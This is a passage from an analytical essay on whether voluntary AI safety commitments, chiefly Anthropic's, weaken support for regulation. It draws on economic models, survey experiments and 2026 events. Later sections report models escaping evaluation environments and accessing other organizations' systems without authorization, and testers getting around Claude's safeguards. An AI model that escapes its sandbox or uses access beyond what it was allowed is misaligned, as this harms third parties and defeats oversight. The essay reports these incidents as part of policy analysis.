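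Governments also depend on companies for expertise and access. Officials who test models under voluntary arrangements need the companies to provide the models and often to explain how they work. Those officials may lose that help if they support a law the companies dislike, which gives them a reason not to support it even if the companies make no threats. British officials had reason to consider this risk in 2024, given reports that most developers had not provided the access they promised.

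A helpful company makes officials more dependent on voluntary access to its models than an unhelpful one does, because it has more to withdraw. A law guaranteeing access would solve the problem, but officials who pushed for it would risk losing the access they already have. However, officials who spend years testing models learn things that make them less dependent. If dependence were holding back legislation, agencies with voluntary access would tend to resist mandatory testing or try to weaken it, especially when they had no other way of getting the models.

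### How voluntary action can lead to law

Voluntary action can also help legislation by proving that a safeguard is feasible, which legislators would struggle to establish if no lab were careful. The company's experience also helps them estimate what a rule would cost, which the rule's opponents have reason to exaggerate. Lyon suggests in Regulation that politicians may find such proof more credible than any lobbying, and cites the chemical company DuPont, whose 1988 promise to stop making ozone-destroying chemicals helped bring about a stricter treaty. The same evidence can have the anchoring effect, though, because a safeguard that a respected company already uses can seem sufficient.

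Once a company has paid for a safeguard, it has a commercial interest in making its rivals pay for one too. A law that requires everyone to have the safeguard costs the company nothing extra and removes its cost disadvantage, but a stricter law would make it spend more. Self-interest therefore gives a leading company a reason to support rules up to about the level of its own practice, and less reason to support anything stricter. Lyon warns that regulators who mainly want to help a favored company may impose rules that reduce competition and do little good.

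A credible threat of law can also make voluntary schemes stricter, even if no law ever passes. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models agreements that polluters join because legislation is possible. In the example with a law worth 100, companies have to increase their voluntary safeguards from 40 to 70 when the campaign's chance of success rises from 50% to certainty. If the cost of that certain campaign then falls from 30 to 15, they have to increase them to 85.

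Maxwell and colleagues found evidence that a growing threat of regulation led companies to release less of certain toxic chemicals. They used growing membership in conservation groups as a sign of that threat. It is therefore hard to learn much by simply comparing industries, because voluntary action will often be strongest where a law was already likely, and a law that follows it may have had the same cause.

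Some unenforceable promises might even be better than legislation. *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant) found that this can happen when industry lobbying of Congress is very effective, and when the company and the regulator do not heavily discount future costs and benefits. The second condition matters because a company that cares little about the future has little reason to keep a promise today to avoid a law later. Frontier labs are racing to release new models every few months, so they seem unlikely to be patient enough. *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements* (Hansen, 1997) is more cautious about such agreements in general, warning that they can raise companies' costs and still leave society worse off.

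Voluntary programs run by governments are less likely to be backed by a serious threat of legislation. According to Lyon, American agencies tend to create them when political opposition has made stronger measures impossible. The Clinton administration, for example, turned to subsidies and voluntary programs after abandoning its proposed energy tax in 1993. Lyon argues that companies will spend more on defeating a bill if they expect subsidies or a voluntary program to follow its failure.

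### When one company acts alone

Most of the ways to forestall legislation described so far work best when a whole industry acts together. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, several companies each benefit from the others' efforts, so they all do less than would be best for them collectively. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, asked whether some companies could do all the work while the rest did nothing.

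Their simplest example has two identical companies, each emitting 10 units of pollution and making a profit of $100. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 to 16, and will impose a tax of $4 per unit if the companies don't achieve this voluntarily. Under the tax, each would cut its emissions to 8 and keep $64. If only one company acts voluntarily, it has to cut its emissions to 6, which leaves it with $84, while the other changes nothing and keeps $100. The first company is still better off acting alone than paying the tax, so it makes the entire cut and its rival avoids the tax at no cost.

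This would be an uncomfortable model for Anthropic, since the least careful companies would benefit most from its good behavior. But a company can hold off the tax alone only if the target is modest. When Dawson and Segerson lowered the target to 12 units, the lone company would have to cut its emissions to 2 and would make $36, the same as under the tax. With any stricter target, it would rather pay the tax.

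It is also much harder for one company to make up for others in AI safety than in pollution control. Extra cuts at one factory can offset a dirty factory elsewhere, but Anthropic cannot cancel out another lab's recklessness by being twice as careful. Suppose four labs each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 7.8%. If one lab became perfectly safe, that chance would fall to about 5.9%, a reduction of roughly a quarter. If the law is worth 100 and a campaign for it costs 30, voluntary safeguards that already provide about 25 of that value leave plenty of reason to campaign.

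So one careful lab should barely affect advocates who understand the situation. It could still have a large effect on officials who assume that the other labs are equally careful, which is why the critics' second premise matters so much. It could also have a large effect if its rivals copied it, particularly if they copied the appearance of its policy more than the substance. Malhotra (2019), summarizing survey experiments on other industries, reported that support for regulation depended more on the share of companies taking part than on how strict their measures were. If the same is true of AI, Anthropic's Race to the Top would be most likely to forestall a law if it led many companies to publish safety policies but few to make them strict.

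## Experiments on voluntary action and support for regulation

The economists' models assume that people want a law less once companies have voluntarily adopted some of what it would require. Researchers have tested this assumption several times, mostly with environmental problems, by telling some people about a company's efforts, telling others nothing, and asking everyone whether they support a law. Support fell in some experiments, rose in others, and hardly changed in others.

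### When a whole industry joins

The best evidence that voluntary action can forestall laws comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018). The three Stanford researchers ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, because all three groups often demand environmental rules. They asked about six environmental issues, such as whether to ban all plastic packaging for food and drink. The conservation group Audubon helped them study the activists, and their study of officials served as a pilot for CivicPulse, a survey panel of people in local government.

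The researchers told each group about voluntary programs in which companies restrained their own behavior, then measured how much regulation people wanted. Relatively modest programs reduced support for much stricter government rules in all three groups. The result for officials is the most relevant to Anthropic, because the argument against the company is about policymakers. But local officials seldom write rules for whole industries, and members of Congress might respond differently. The result for activists is also striking, because they presumably knew and cared more about the issues than most voters. It fits the economists' idea that even committed campaigners may decide a law is no longer worth the trouble.

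The effect depended heavily on how many companies took part. In a working paper, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) wrote that support for regulation fell only when nearly all companies in an industry had joined. In the published article, they wrote that the effects were strongest when all companies had joined. The earlier wording would mean that one careful company acting alone does not reduce support for regulation, while the later wording allows for a smaller effect.

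People have reason to care about participation. If half of an industry has joined a program, the other half is an obvious target for a law, and the companies that joined show that the others could too. Once every company has joined, supporters of the law have to argue that the program itself is too weak. That argument is harder to make to people who don't know the details, which may be why participation mattered more than strictness in Malhotra's later summary.

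Swiss research offers some support for this. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer concluded in a 2021 article that voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure to regulate what firms do abroad. The article is listed on NRP 73's project page, *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*.

### When one company acts

Experiments on individual companies have mostly found the opposite. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies of politically contested practices, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. The studies tested how people respond to a law requiring such a practice after companies have already adopted it. People might lose interest in the law because they think the private sector is handling the problem, or the companies' announcement might alert them to a problem that needs regulating.

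Dana and Nadler found that corporate announcements can increase support for the law, but the effect depends on a person's politics. Other researchers, apparently summarizing the same work, later described the increase as moderate and strongest among conservatives. One plausible reason is that a conservative who distrusts environmental campaigners may trust a large company that has decided it can afford the change. Dana and Nadler suggested that legislators could use corporate endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

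The most thorough test of the question is *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023). ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, and refers to corporate efforts in those areas. The paper's two experiments used real companies and proposals, and included more than 2,800 people chosen to resemble the American population.

In their first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and others did not. Within each group, some participants learned that Coca-Cola supported a bill to put a refundable deposit on plastic bottles, some learned that it opposed the bill, and some were told nothing about its position. The researchers could describe either position without lying because Coca-Cola had supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on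 participants' support for the bill.

The voluntary actions also had no meaningful effect on how well Coca-Cola could persuade people, even though participants who read about them thought the company more moral and more credible. This matters for Anthropic because critics fear that a respected lab can talk people into weak rules, and defenders hope that it can talk them into strong ones. In this experiment, a better reputation didn't help the company persuade people in either direction. But the participants were members of the public reading about a soft drinks company, and a senator who relies on a lab's experts to explain the technology might be easier to persuade.

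Kim and colleagues designed the second experiment to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views about them and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that issue. Participants read real marketing material about Walmart's efforts to reduce the harm and supporting material from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Everyone also read arguments against regulation, so nobody would feel obliged to favor it. The researchers then asked about a ban on lawn and garden use, a complete ban, and a labeling requirement.

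Support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher among people who had read about Walmart than among people who had not. When Kim and colleagues compared each person's answers with the same person's other answers, the increase was about 5 points. They considered both differences too small to matter much in practice. Some of the increase may also be due to Friends of the Earth, since an environmental group's involvement could remind people that the problem is serious.

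The participants' other answers suggest why the overall change was so small. People who had read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, and those who thought this tended to support regulation more. But they also thought the problem was already being fixed, a belief that tended to go with less support. These beliefs were not assigned at random, so they may not have caused the change in support. If they did, an announcement of voluntary action can reduce support for regulation by reassuring people, and can offset that effect by making the company seem less opposed to regulation.

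### Why the results differ

Kim and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which a whole industry takes part, and found no statistically detectable fall in support for regulation. Among participants who passed a check on what they believed companies were doing, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, a marginally significant result. They described a difference of about 3 points as one seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary), so a 2-point fall would be less than a tenth of one.

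| Experiment | Who acted | Law in question | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malhotra and colleagues | Different shares of an industry | Much stricter than the voluntary program | Fell, most strongly when all companies joined |
| Kim and colleagues, repeating that test | Whole industry | Rules on neonicotinoids | No clear change, or a fall of under 2 points |
| Dana and Nadler | Individual companies | The same practice, made compulsory | Could rise, depending on people's politics |
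| Kim and colleagues, Coca-Cola | One company | Deposits on plastic bottles | No significant change |
| Kim and colleagues, Walmart | One company, with an environmental group's backing | Two bans and a labeling rule | Rose by about 3 to 5 points |

The studies disagree partly because they measured support for different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that matched what companies were already doing, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further. A voluntary program could easily make someone more supportive of a law that makes it compulsory and less supportive of a stricter one. For AI, companies' safety policies would then raise support for a transparency law and lower it for a licensing law, and a poll about "regulation" in general could miss both effects.

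Strictness probably isn't the whole explanation, because one of the three laws in the Walmart experiment was a complete ban and support still rose overall. Participation explains that result better, because one company's efforts leave the rest of the industry unregulated and so give people little reason to stop supporting a law of any kind.

Neither difference explains why the fall in support nearly vanished when Kim and colleagues repeated the test. The original effect on the public may have been smaller than it appeared. Many people may also have already assumed by 2023 that companies were making such efforts, a possibility Kim and colleagues recognized when they added a question about it. Telling these people about a voluntary program would not change their minds, even if that assumption had already made them less interested in a law. The repeat covered only members of the public, so it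 did not test the original findings about activists and officials.

### From survey answers to votes

Saying that one supports a law takes no effort, so a survey may show changes in support that would disappear when people have to act. *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment that addressed this problem by offering people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund shortly before a real referendum on a Swiss climate law. The concern was that people who had done something for the climate by investing would feel less need to support the law. An earlier version, *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?* (2023), gives the Swiss sample as 2,051 people.

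The offer did not reduce support for climate regulation, which the researchers measured by political donations and voting intentions. If anything, support rose modestly, and a second experiment in Britain gave similar results. These measures are better than a survey question, and the results make it less likely that voluntary action generally makes people less willing to act politically. But the participants were deciding what to do with their own money, and they might react differently to hearing that companies had taken care of the problem for them.

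Surveys are even weaker evidence of how a legislature will act. If average public support for an AI bill fell from 70 to 68 on a 100-point scale, few legislators would notice. A similar drop among the few legislators whose votes decide the outcome could defeat the bill, but experiments on the public can't show whether that happens. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their studies provide little evidence about companies that lobby regulators directly, or about whether voluntary efforts lead activists to pressure companies instead of campaigning for a law.

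Surveys could also miss forestalling altogether if officials use voluntary commitments as an excuse not to regulate. A minister who never wanted to regulate AI can point to the Seoul commitments when a journalist asks about legislation, without finding them reassuring. A survey would show no change in that minister's beliefs, even though the commitments had made it easier to do nothing.

### What is known about AI

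No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people about AI companies' safety pledges changes their support for AI regulation. The closest is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports an experiment in seven countries. Participants judged possible systems of AI regulation that differed in several features at once, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. On average, people preferred government authority to private authority, whether the AI was for the workplace, policing or warfare. However, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference between the two. Participants also favored safety over innovation on average.

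So self-governance starts with weak public support in most of these countries. The experiment doesn't show how much that support would grow if people learned that every major lab had published a safety policy.

If reassurance worked mainly by making people trust AI companies, those who trust technology firms should want less regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no significant relationship between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, although people who saw AI as a high risk did want more regulation. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an analysis of American survey data from 2023, the relationship between trust in AI companies and support for regulation changed when the analysis accounted for perceived risk. Trust in the companies may reduce people's fear of AI and therefore their support for regulation, but it is equally possible that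 people who already fear AI are less willing to trust the companies that build it.

Perceived risk is also the biggest difference between AI and the environmental cases. People who read Anthropic's RSP learn about possible catastrophes, and some of them may want a law for the first time. People who read Coca-Cola's pledges don't learn anything alarming about plastic.

However, people who judge voluntary action by how many companies have joined could be badly wrong about AI. If every shop stops selling an insecticide, fewer bees are exposed to it, but AI may be just as dangerous after every lab publishes a safety policy.

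A useful experiment on AI would tell some participants that one lab had made commitments and others that all the leading labs had, and would describe the commitments as strict to some and loose to others. It would then measure support for transparency laws and licensing separately, among legislators' staff as well as the public. The only difficult part might be recruiting the staff.

### The consequence for the Race to the Top

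If these results carry over to AI, a single careful lab should do very little to prevent regulation. Most people who hear about the lab's conduct will either keep their views or become slightly more favorable to regulation, and a law that matches the lab's own practice may become easier to pass. On this evidence, the critics' argument fails when it is about Anthropic's conduct alone.

But as Anthropic's Race to the Top comes closer to succeeding, the industry moves toward the near-universal participation at which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect. This does not take long, because there are so few frontier labs. If a legislator thinks of the industry as six companies, the number that joined the White House accord of September 2026, only five need to follow the first.

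Whether participation looks complete depends on which companies people count. A member of Congress thinking of the best-known American labs might conclude that every company has signed something, while one who is worried about China might notice that DeepSeek did not join the original Seoul commitments. A conspicuous holdout probably helps the case for legislation, because lawmakers can point to a specific company that the law would cover.

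This makes it awkward for Anthropic to take credit for its rivals' safety policies, because if its example led to them, it shares responsibility for any complacency they cause. If its rivals were mainly responding to governments, Anthropic is less responsible, but the Race to the Top has also achieved less than Amodei believes.

Wide participation would be less worrying if companies reliably kept their promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see whether formal commitments to self-policing improved compliance. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less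 likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

Their study offers a mostly discouraging comparison, though it is not an experiment and a factory with an emissions permit is very different from an AI lab. Anthropic wrote its first RSP without anyone threatening to punish it, which is a good sign by this standard, but no inspector in the United States was watching the labs the way regulators watched those factories. The companies that join last may also be the ones that care least about safety. If so, the industry would appear to govern itself, and the case for a law would look weakest, just when the companies least likely to keep their promises signed up.

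## Whether AI companies have kept their commitments

Officials who relax because companies have promised to be careful are making a mistake only if the promises are weak or the companies don't keep them. The 2023 White House commitments are the easiest to check because sixteen companies signed nearly the same text: seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024.

### Scoring the White House commitments

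Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies. The eight commitments don't specify what a company must do to fulfill them, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, using wording from the commitments. For instance, they turned the promise to protect model weights into three questions: whether the company stores the weights securely, whether it has a program for detecting insiders who might steal them, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

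A company earned a point only if the researchers found evidence, published by the company itself by the end of 2024, that it had done what the question described. News reports, leaks and outside analyses didn't count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%.

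| Commitment | Average of 16 companies | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 100% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 50% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 100% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | 67% |

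The paper gives two different averages for protecting model weights, apparently because it counts Palantir as scoring zero in one place and full marks in another. This was the weakest area by either average. It matters because a thief who copies a model can remove the safeguards around it. Some of the low scorers hardly develop models, though, so they have few weights to protect.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models) examine their models. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered every kind of risk named in the commitments.

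Companies that signed later did worse. The July 2023 group averaged 69%, the September group averaged 45%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest. This fits the worry that the last companies to join a voluntary scheme are the least likely to honor it, although Apple had only five months to publish anything before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

An official who assumed that all sixteen companies kept their commitments as well as Anthropic did would have overestimated their average score by 27 points. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, averaged 74%, so the same assumption about them would have been much closer. But xAI, which also builds frontier models, has no score because it never signed the White House commitments.

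### Why a good score may not mean good conduct

A company can keep a promise without publishing proof. Only one of the eight commitments was to report to the public, and a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights might help someone steal them. The researchers gave Anthropic a zero for helping with society's greatest challenges because they found no adequate published evidence that it had, which doesn't show that it did nothing. By July 2026, Anthropic was listing a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation that includes vaccine research, and this would probably earn it a point today.

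The method can also be too generous. Many companies got full credit on the four questions about marking AI-generated sound and images because they didn't produce any. Anthropic was one of them, and without those questions its score falls from 80% to 77%. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company was doing something that undermined them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by partnering with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

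All 30 questions carry equal weight, so joining a government consortium, which all sixteen companies had done, earned as much as setting up a program against insider theft. A point also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. Every company published what its models could do, for example, but companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the companies would have done it without promising.

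Anthropic is unusually good at documenting its work. The researchers praised its web page listing the actions it had taken on each commitment, but noted that such a page doesn't prove the company has met any particular standard. An official who read the page and the score could easily become more confident than either justifies. The evidence also ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover the security incidents of 2026 or the most important change Anthropic has made to its own promises.

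### The promise to pause

In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-executive director Sarah Myers West summarized the central promise of Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy: if the company believed it could no longer control its tools, "they would stop building them."

Anthropic had already loosened a smaller promise. In 2023 it said it would define safety level 4, including its warning tests, before it trained a level 3 model. When it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards in May 2025, its policy described level 4 capabilities in general terms but no longer included the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

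The larger change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic published version 3.0 and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. According to The AI Monitor, the company argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, partly because a careful lab that fell behind would be less able to do safety research at the frontier. In a passage on its Transparency Hub that doesn't mention pausing, Anthropic gives a much more general reason, saying that it updated the policy "to reflect our current understanding of AI and mitigating catastrophic risk".

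Critics saw the revision as proof that competition leads companies to weaken their promises. The AI Monitor wrote that under competitive pressure a company's unilateral commitment can become negotiable "precisely when it is most needed". Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies more reason to loosen their commitments. This cycle is the opposite of Amodei's Race to the Top. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought less had been lost because, in her view, the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots already cause.

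Anthropic may not have broken its word, since its 2023 policy allowed for revisions and its conduct might have complied with whichever version was in force at the time. But a promise that the company can withdraw when keeping it becomes burdensome protects outsiders much less than its text suggests.

The revision also fits awkwardly with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic still lists among its own, because the condition they set for stopping doesn't depend on what rivals do. But the Seoul text is flexible enough that Anthropic can probably argue it still complies.

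Some goals in the safety roadmap that Anthropic introduced with the new policy are specific enough to check. One, described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal method for getting past the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic set a deadline of January 1, 2027, and announced in October 2026 that it had met the goal. This is useful, but missing the deadline would not have stopped the company from training any model.

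The new policy has kept changing too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and to the rules for reviewing the reports. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, but it means that officials who want to know what Anthropic has promised have to keep checking.

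### Restraint without a promise

Anthropic has held back models since it dropped the promise. In *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei says that the company first had its powerful Mythos-class models in February, the month of the revision, but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. He wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

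Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed the February revision among his reasons for doubting Anthropic. Calvin also objected that the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to satisfy the law, is weaker than the RSP and has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. The more ambitious promises are therefore in the RSP, where they are harder to enforce. According to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic's costly safety decisions far outweighed its mistakes.

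Then, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behavior matches human intentions). He said no specific incident had prompted the delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic thus paused on its own, at least briefly, nine months after giving up its commitment to do so. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*.

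It is unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors evidently didn't think it would do much damage. But StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

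These decisions count against the idea that Anthropic will always put speed first, but the company could have decided otherwise without breaking any rule. Amodei says in the November essay that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". That commitment depends on the company's beliefs, whereas the 2023 policy had specified tests and conditions for a pause.

### "Not a safe AI company"

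The most prominent attack on Anthropic's reputation, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came twelve days before that announcement. Organized by the Center for AI Safety, it says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its introduction acknowledges that rivals are in the same race, but says that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation to advance its commercial and political ambitions. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

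The center's main evidence of broken commitments is the February revision. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists it as one of three charges against Anthropic, along with promoting self-improving AI to investors while warning about it, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The statement says Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", which is unfair to the main change, because Anthropic published the new policy and TIME reported the same day that the company had dropped its central pledge. The word better fits the removal of the level 4 warning tests, because the company's main summary of its revisions didn't mention the removal.

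Amodei had answered the charge about the revision in his October reply to Calvin, where he also said that harsh criticism of companies like his was healthy. The statement makes it harder to argue that Anthropic reassures everyone, because many well-informed people looked at its record and became alarmed. But they thought its reputation was still strong enough to be worth attacking just before the share sale, and a busy legislator may know the reputation without knowing the details of the policy.

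### What the revision means for the case for law

The February revision is good evidence that a voluntary rule can't hold a company to a course it no longer believes in. American car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles are safe, as The AI Monitor points out, but a federal agency can investigate defects and force a recall. Nobody outside Anthropic had comparable power to enforce its promise to pause. Anthropic's later delays don't change this, because in each case the company was doing what its leaders already thought best, which doesn't show that a rule would work when they disagreed with it.

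A defender of Anthropic could accept all of that and still think the revision helped the case for law. If the company had kept its promise for years without having to pause, officials could have cited it as proof that self-governance works. Instead, the lab best known for caution explained publicly that it couldn't stop alone, which is a strong argument for a rule that would make everyone stop. Amodei has since called for a law that would block the training of dangerous models.

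This defense is plausible, but it leaves out the 29 months in which the promise could still reassure officials. The people who drew the lesson most loudly in 2026 already doubted voluntary rules, so their reaction is weak evidence that the revision changed any undecided official's mind.

Anthropic's reasoning can also be used to argue against legislation. If a lab that pauses alone hands the lead to careless rivals, a country that regulates alone might hand it to another country, and Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A senator could conclude from the February explanation that Congress should bind every American lab or none. The choice depends largely on how much of the American lead a law would use up. Amodei says that lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, and Anthropic's own delay will take at least six weeks.

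## Voluntary model testing and the September 2026 White House accord

Since 2024, Anthropic has let the US government test its models, so the company is no longer the only one looking for dangers in them. But the testing is voluntary, as are the arrangements the government and the industry have since added. The most prominent is an accord that President Trump and six companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. That same day, a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have required developers to share new models with the government before release. Officials had to explain in public why they did or didn't want a law, which makes the day a useful test of premise 2, that policymakers generalize from careful labs to the whole industry, and premise 3, that this weakens their support for binding rules.

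### Testing by agreement

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. The institute would get access to major new models before and after release, test them, and suggest improvements. It couldn't order either company to accept a suggestion or delay a release, and each company was free to stop cooperating.

In an early test, the institute and its British counterpart examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published their findings in November 2024, about four weeks after Anthropic had released the model. Using publicly known methods, the American testers got around the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. They noted that other AI systems had similar weaknesses. The agreement left Anthropic to decide whether such safeguards were good enough for release, a decision an official would have had to make under a licensing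 law.

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let CAISI test their models, bringing the number of participating companies from two to five in 21 months. After that, a law that only required these five companies to share their models would have changed little, except that they could no longer back out. Giving someone in government the power to act on a bad test result would have made a much bigger difference.

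### The June order and the August framework

Trump signed an executive order on June 2 after postponing it in May. It encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Because the order is voluntary, a developer can refuse access or release a model even if the reviewers object to what they find.

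The order is mainly about cybersecurity. The machine-generated summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and classified benchmarks for AI models. Early access could give a power grid operator, for example, time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use the new model to exploit them.

Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days. That was not excessive, since security researchers often give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. But in such a close race, a company that waited that long could lose most of its lead.

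It is unclear who pressed for the shorter period. The advocates of market-led development who welcomed it may not have caused it. If a lab asked for it to save time, that was ordinary lobbying and wouldn't show that the labs' good behavior had reassured anyone.

In August, the administration prepared a voluntary framework for reviewing models but did not publish it. Keeping some of the tests secret makes sense, since a list of attacks that work on a model would help attackers. It is harder to see why the whole procedure should be secret. Unless it is published, outsiders can't tell what reviewers do when they find a serious danger, or what happens if the company wants to go ahead anyway.

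This secrecy could make voluntary testing more reassuring than it should be. A senator who hears that the government has reviewed a model will probably assume it passed, though there may have been no standard to pass. Government testing could then legitimize self-governance more than a company's own safety policy does, because people would think the government had made a decision that the company still makes alone.

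### The summer's security incidents

Between July and September, several labs disclosed that their models had got into computer systems they were not supposed to access. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) traces the run of incidents at OpenAI to a July breach of Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. In the week before the White House meeting, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had tried to access an Australian government site. The following weekend, it disclosed that they had also accessed the websites of three US federal agencies, and on the Monday said it was canceling the release of its latest model.

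*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and then accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta also disclosed a case in which a model got out of its test environment. A legislator who had seen Anthropic as the lab with safety under control now had a reason to doubt it, although the company's willingness to report its own cases may have eased that doubt.

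The 30-day review could not have prevented incidents like these, because it applies to models nearly ready for release. Anthropic's models escaped while the company was still evaluating them. Restoring the 90-day period would have helped only if the government had checked how the labs ran their tests as well as what the finished models could do.

By mid-September, the incidents and the labs' own warnings had increased the demand for a law. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a dire warning about the technology, and that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all said AI development needed to slow down. Industry proposals relied on companies working together and, to some extent, on government regulation. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders to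 hold a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

### The accord

Trump published the agreement on his social network, Truth Social, as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. The document is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has one page of text and one page of signatures. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

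Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the White House lunch that day, but *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists neither company as a signatory. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments, so the new list is shorter than the old one. It does include xAI, the most conspicuous frontier lab not to sign in 2023.

Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

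1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. These should also ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
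4. An independent committee of the board to oversee all this work, receive reports from everyone involved and ensure that problems are fixed.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

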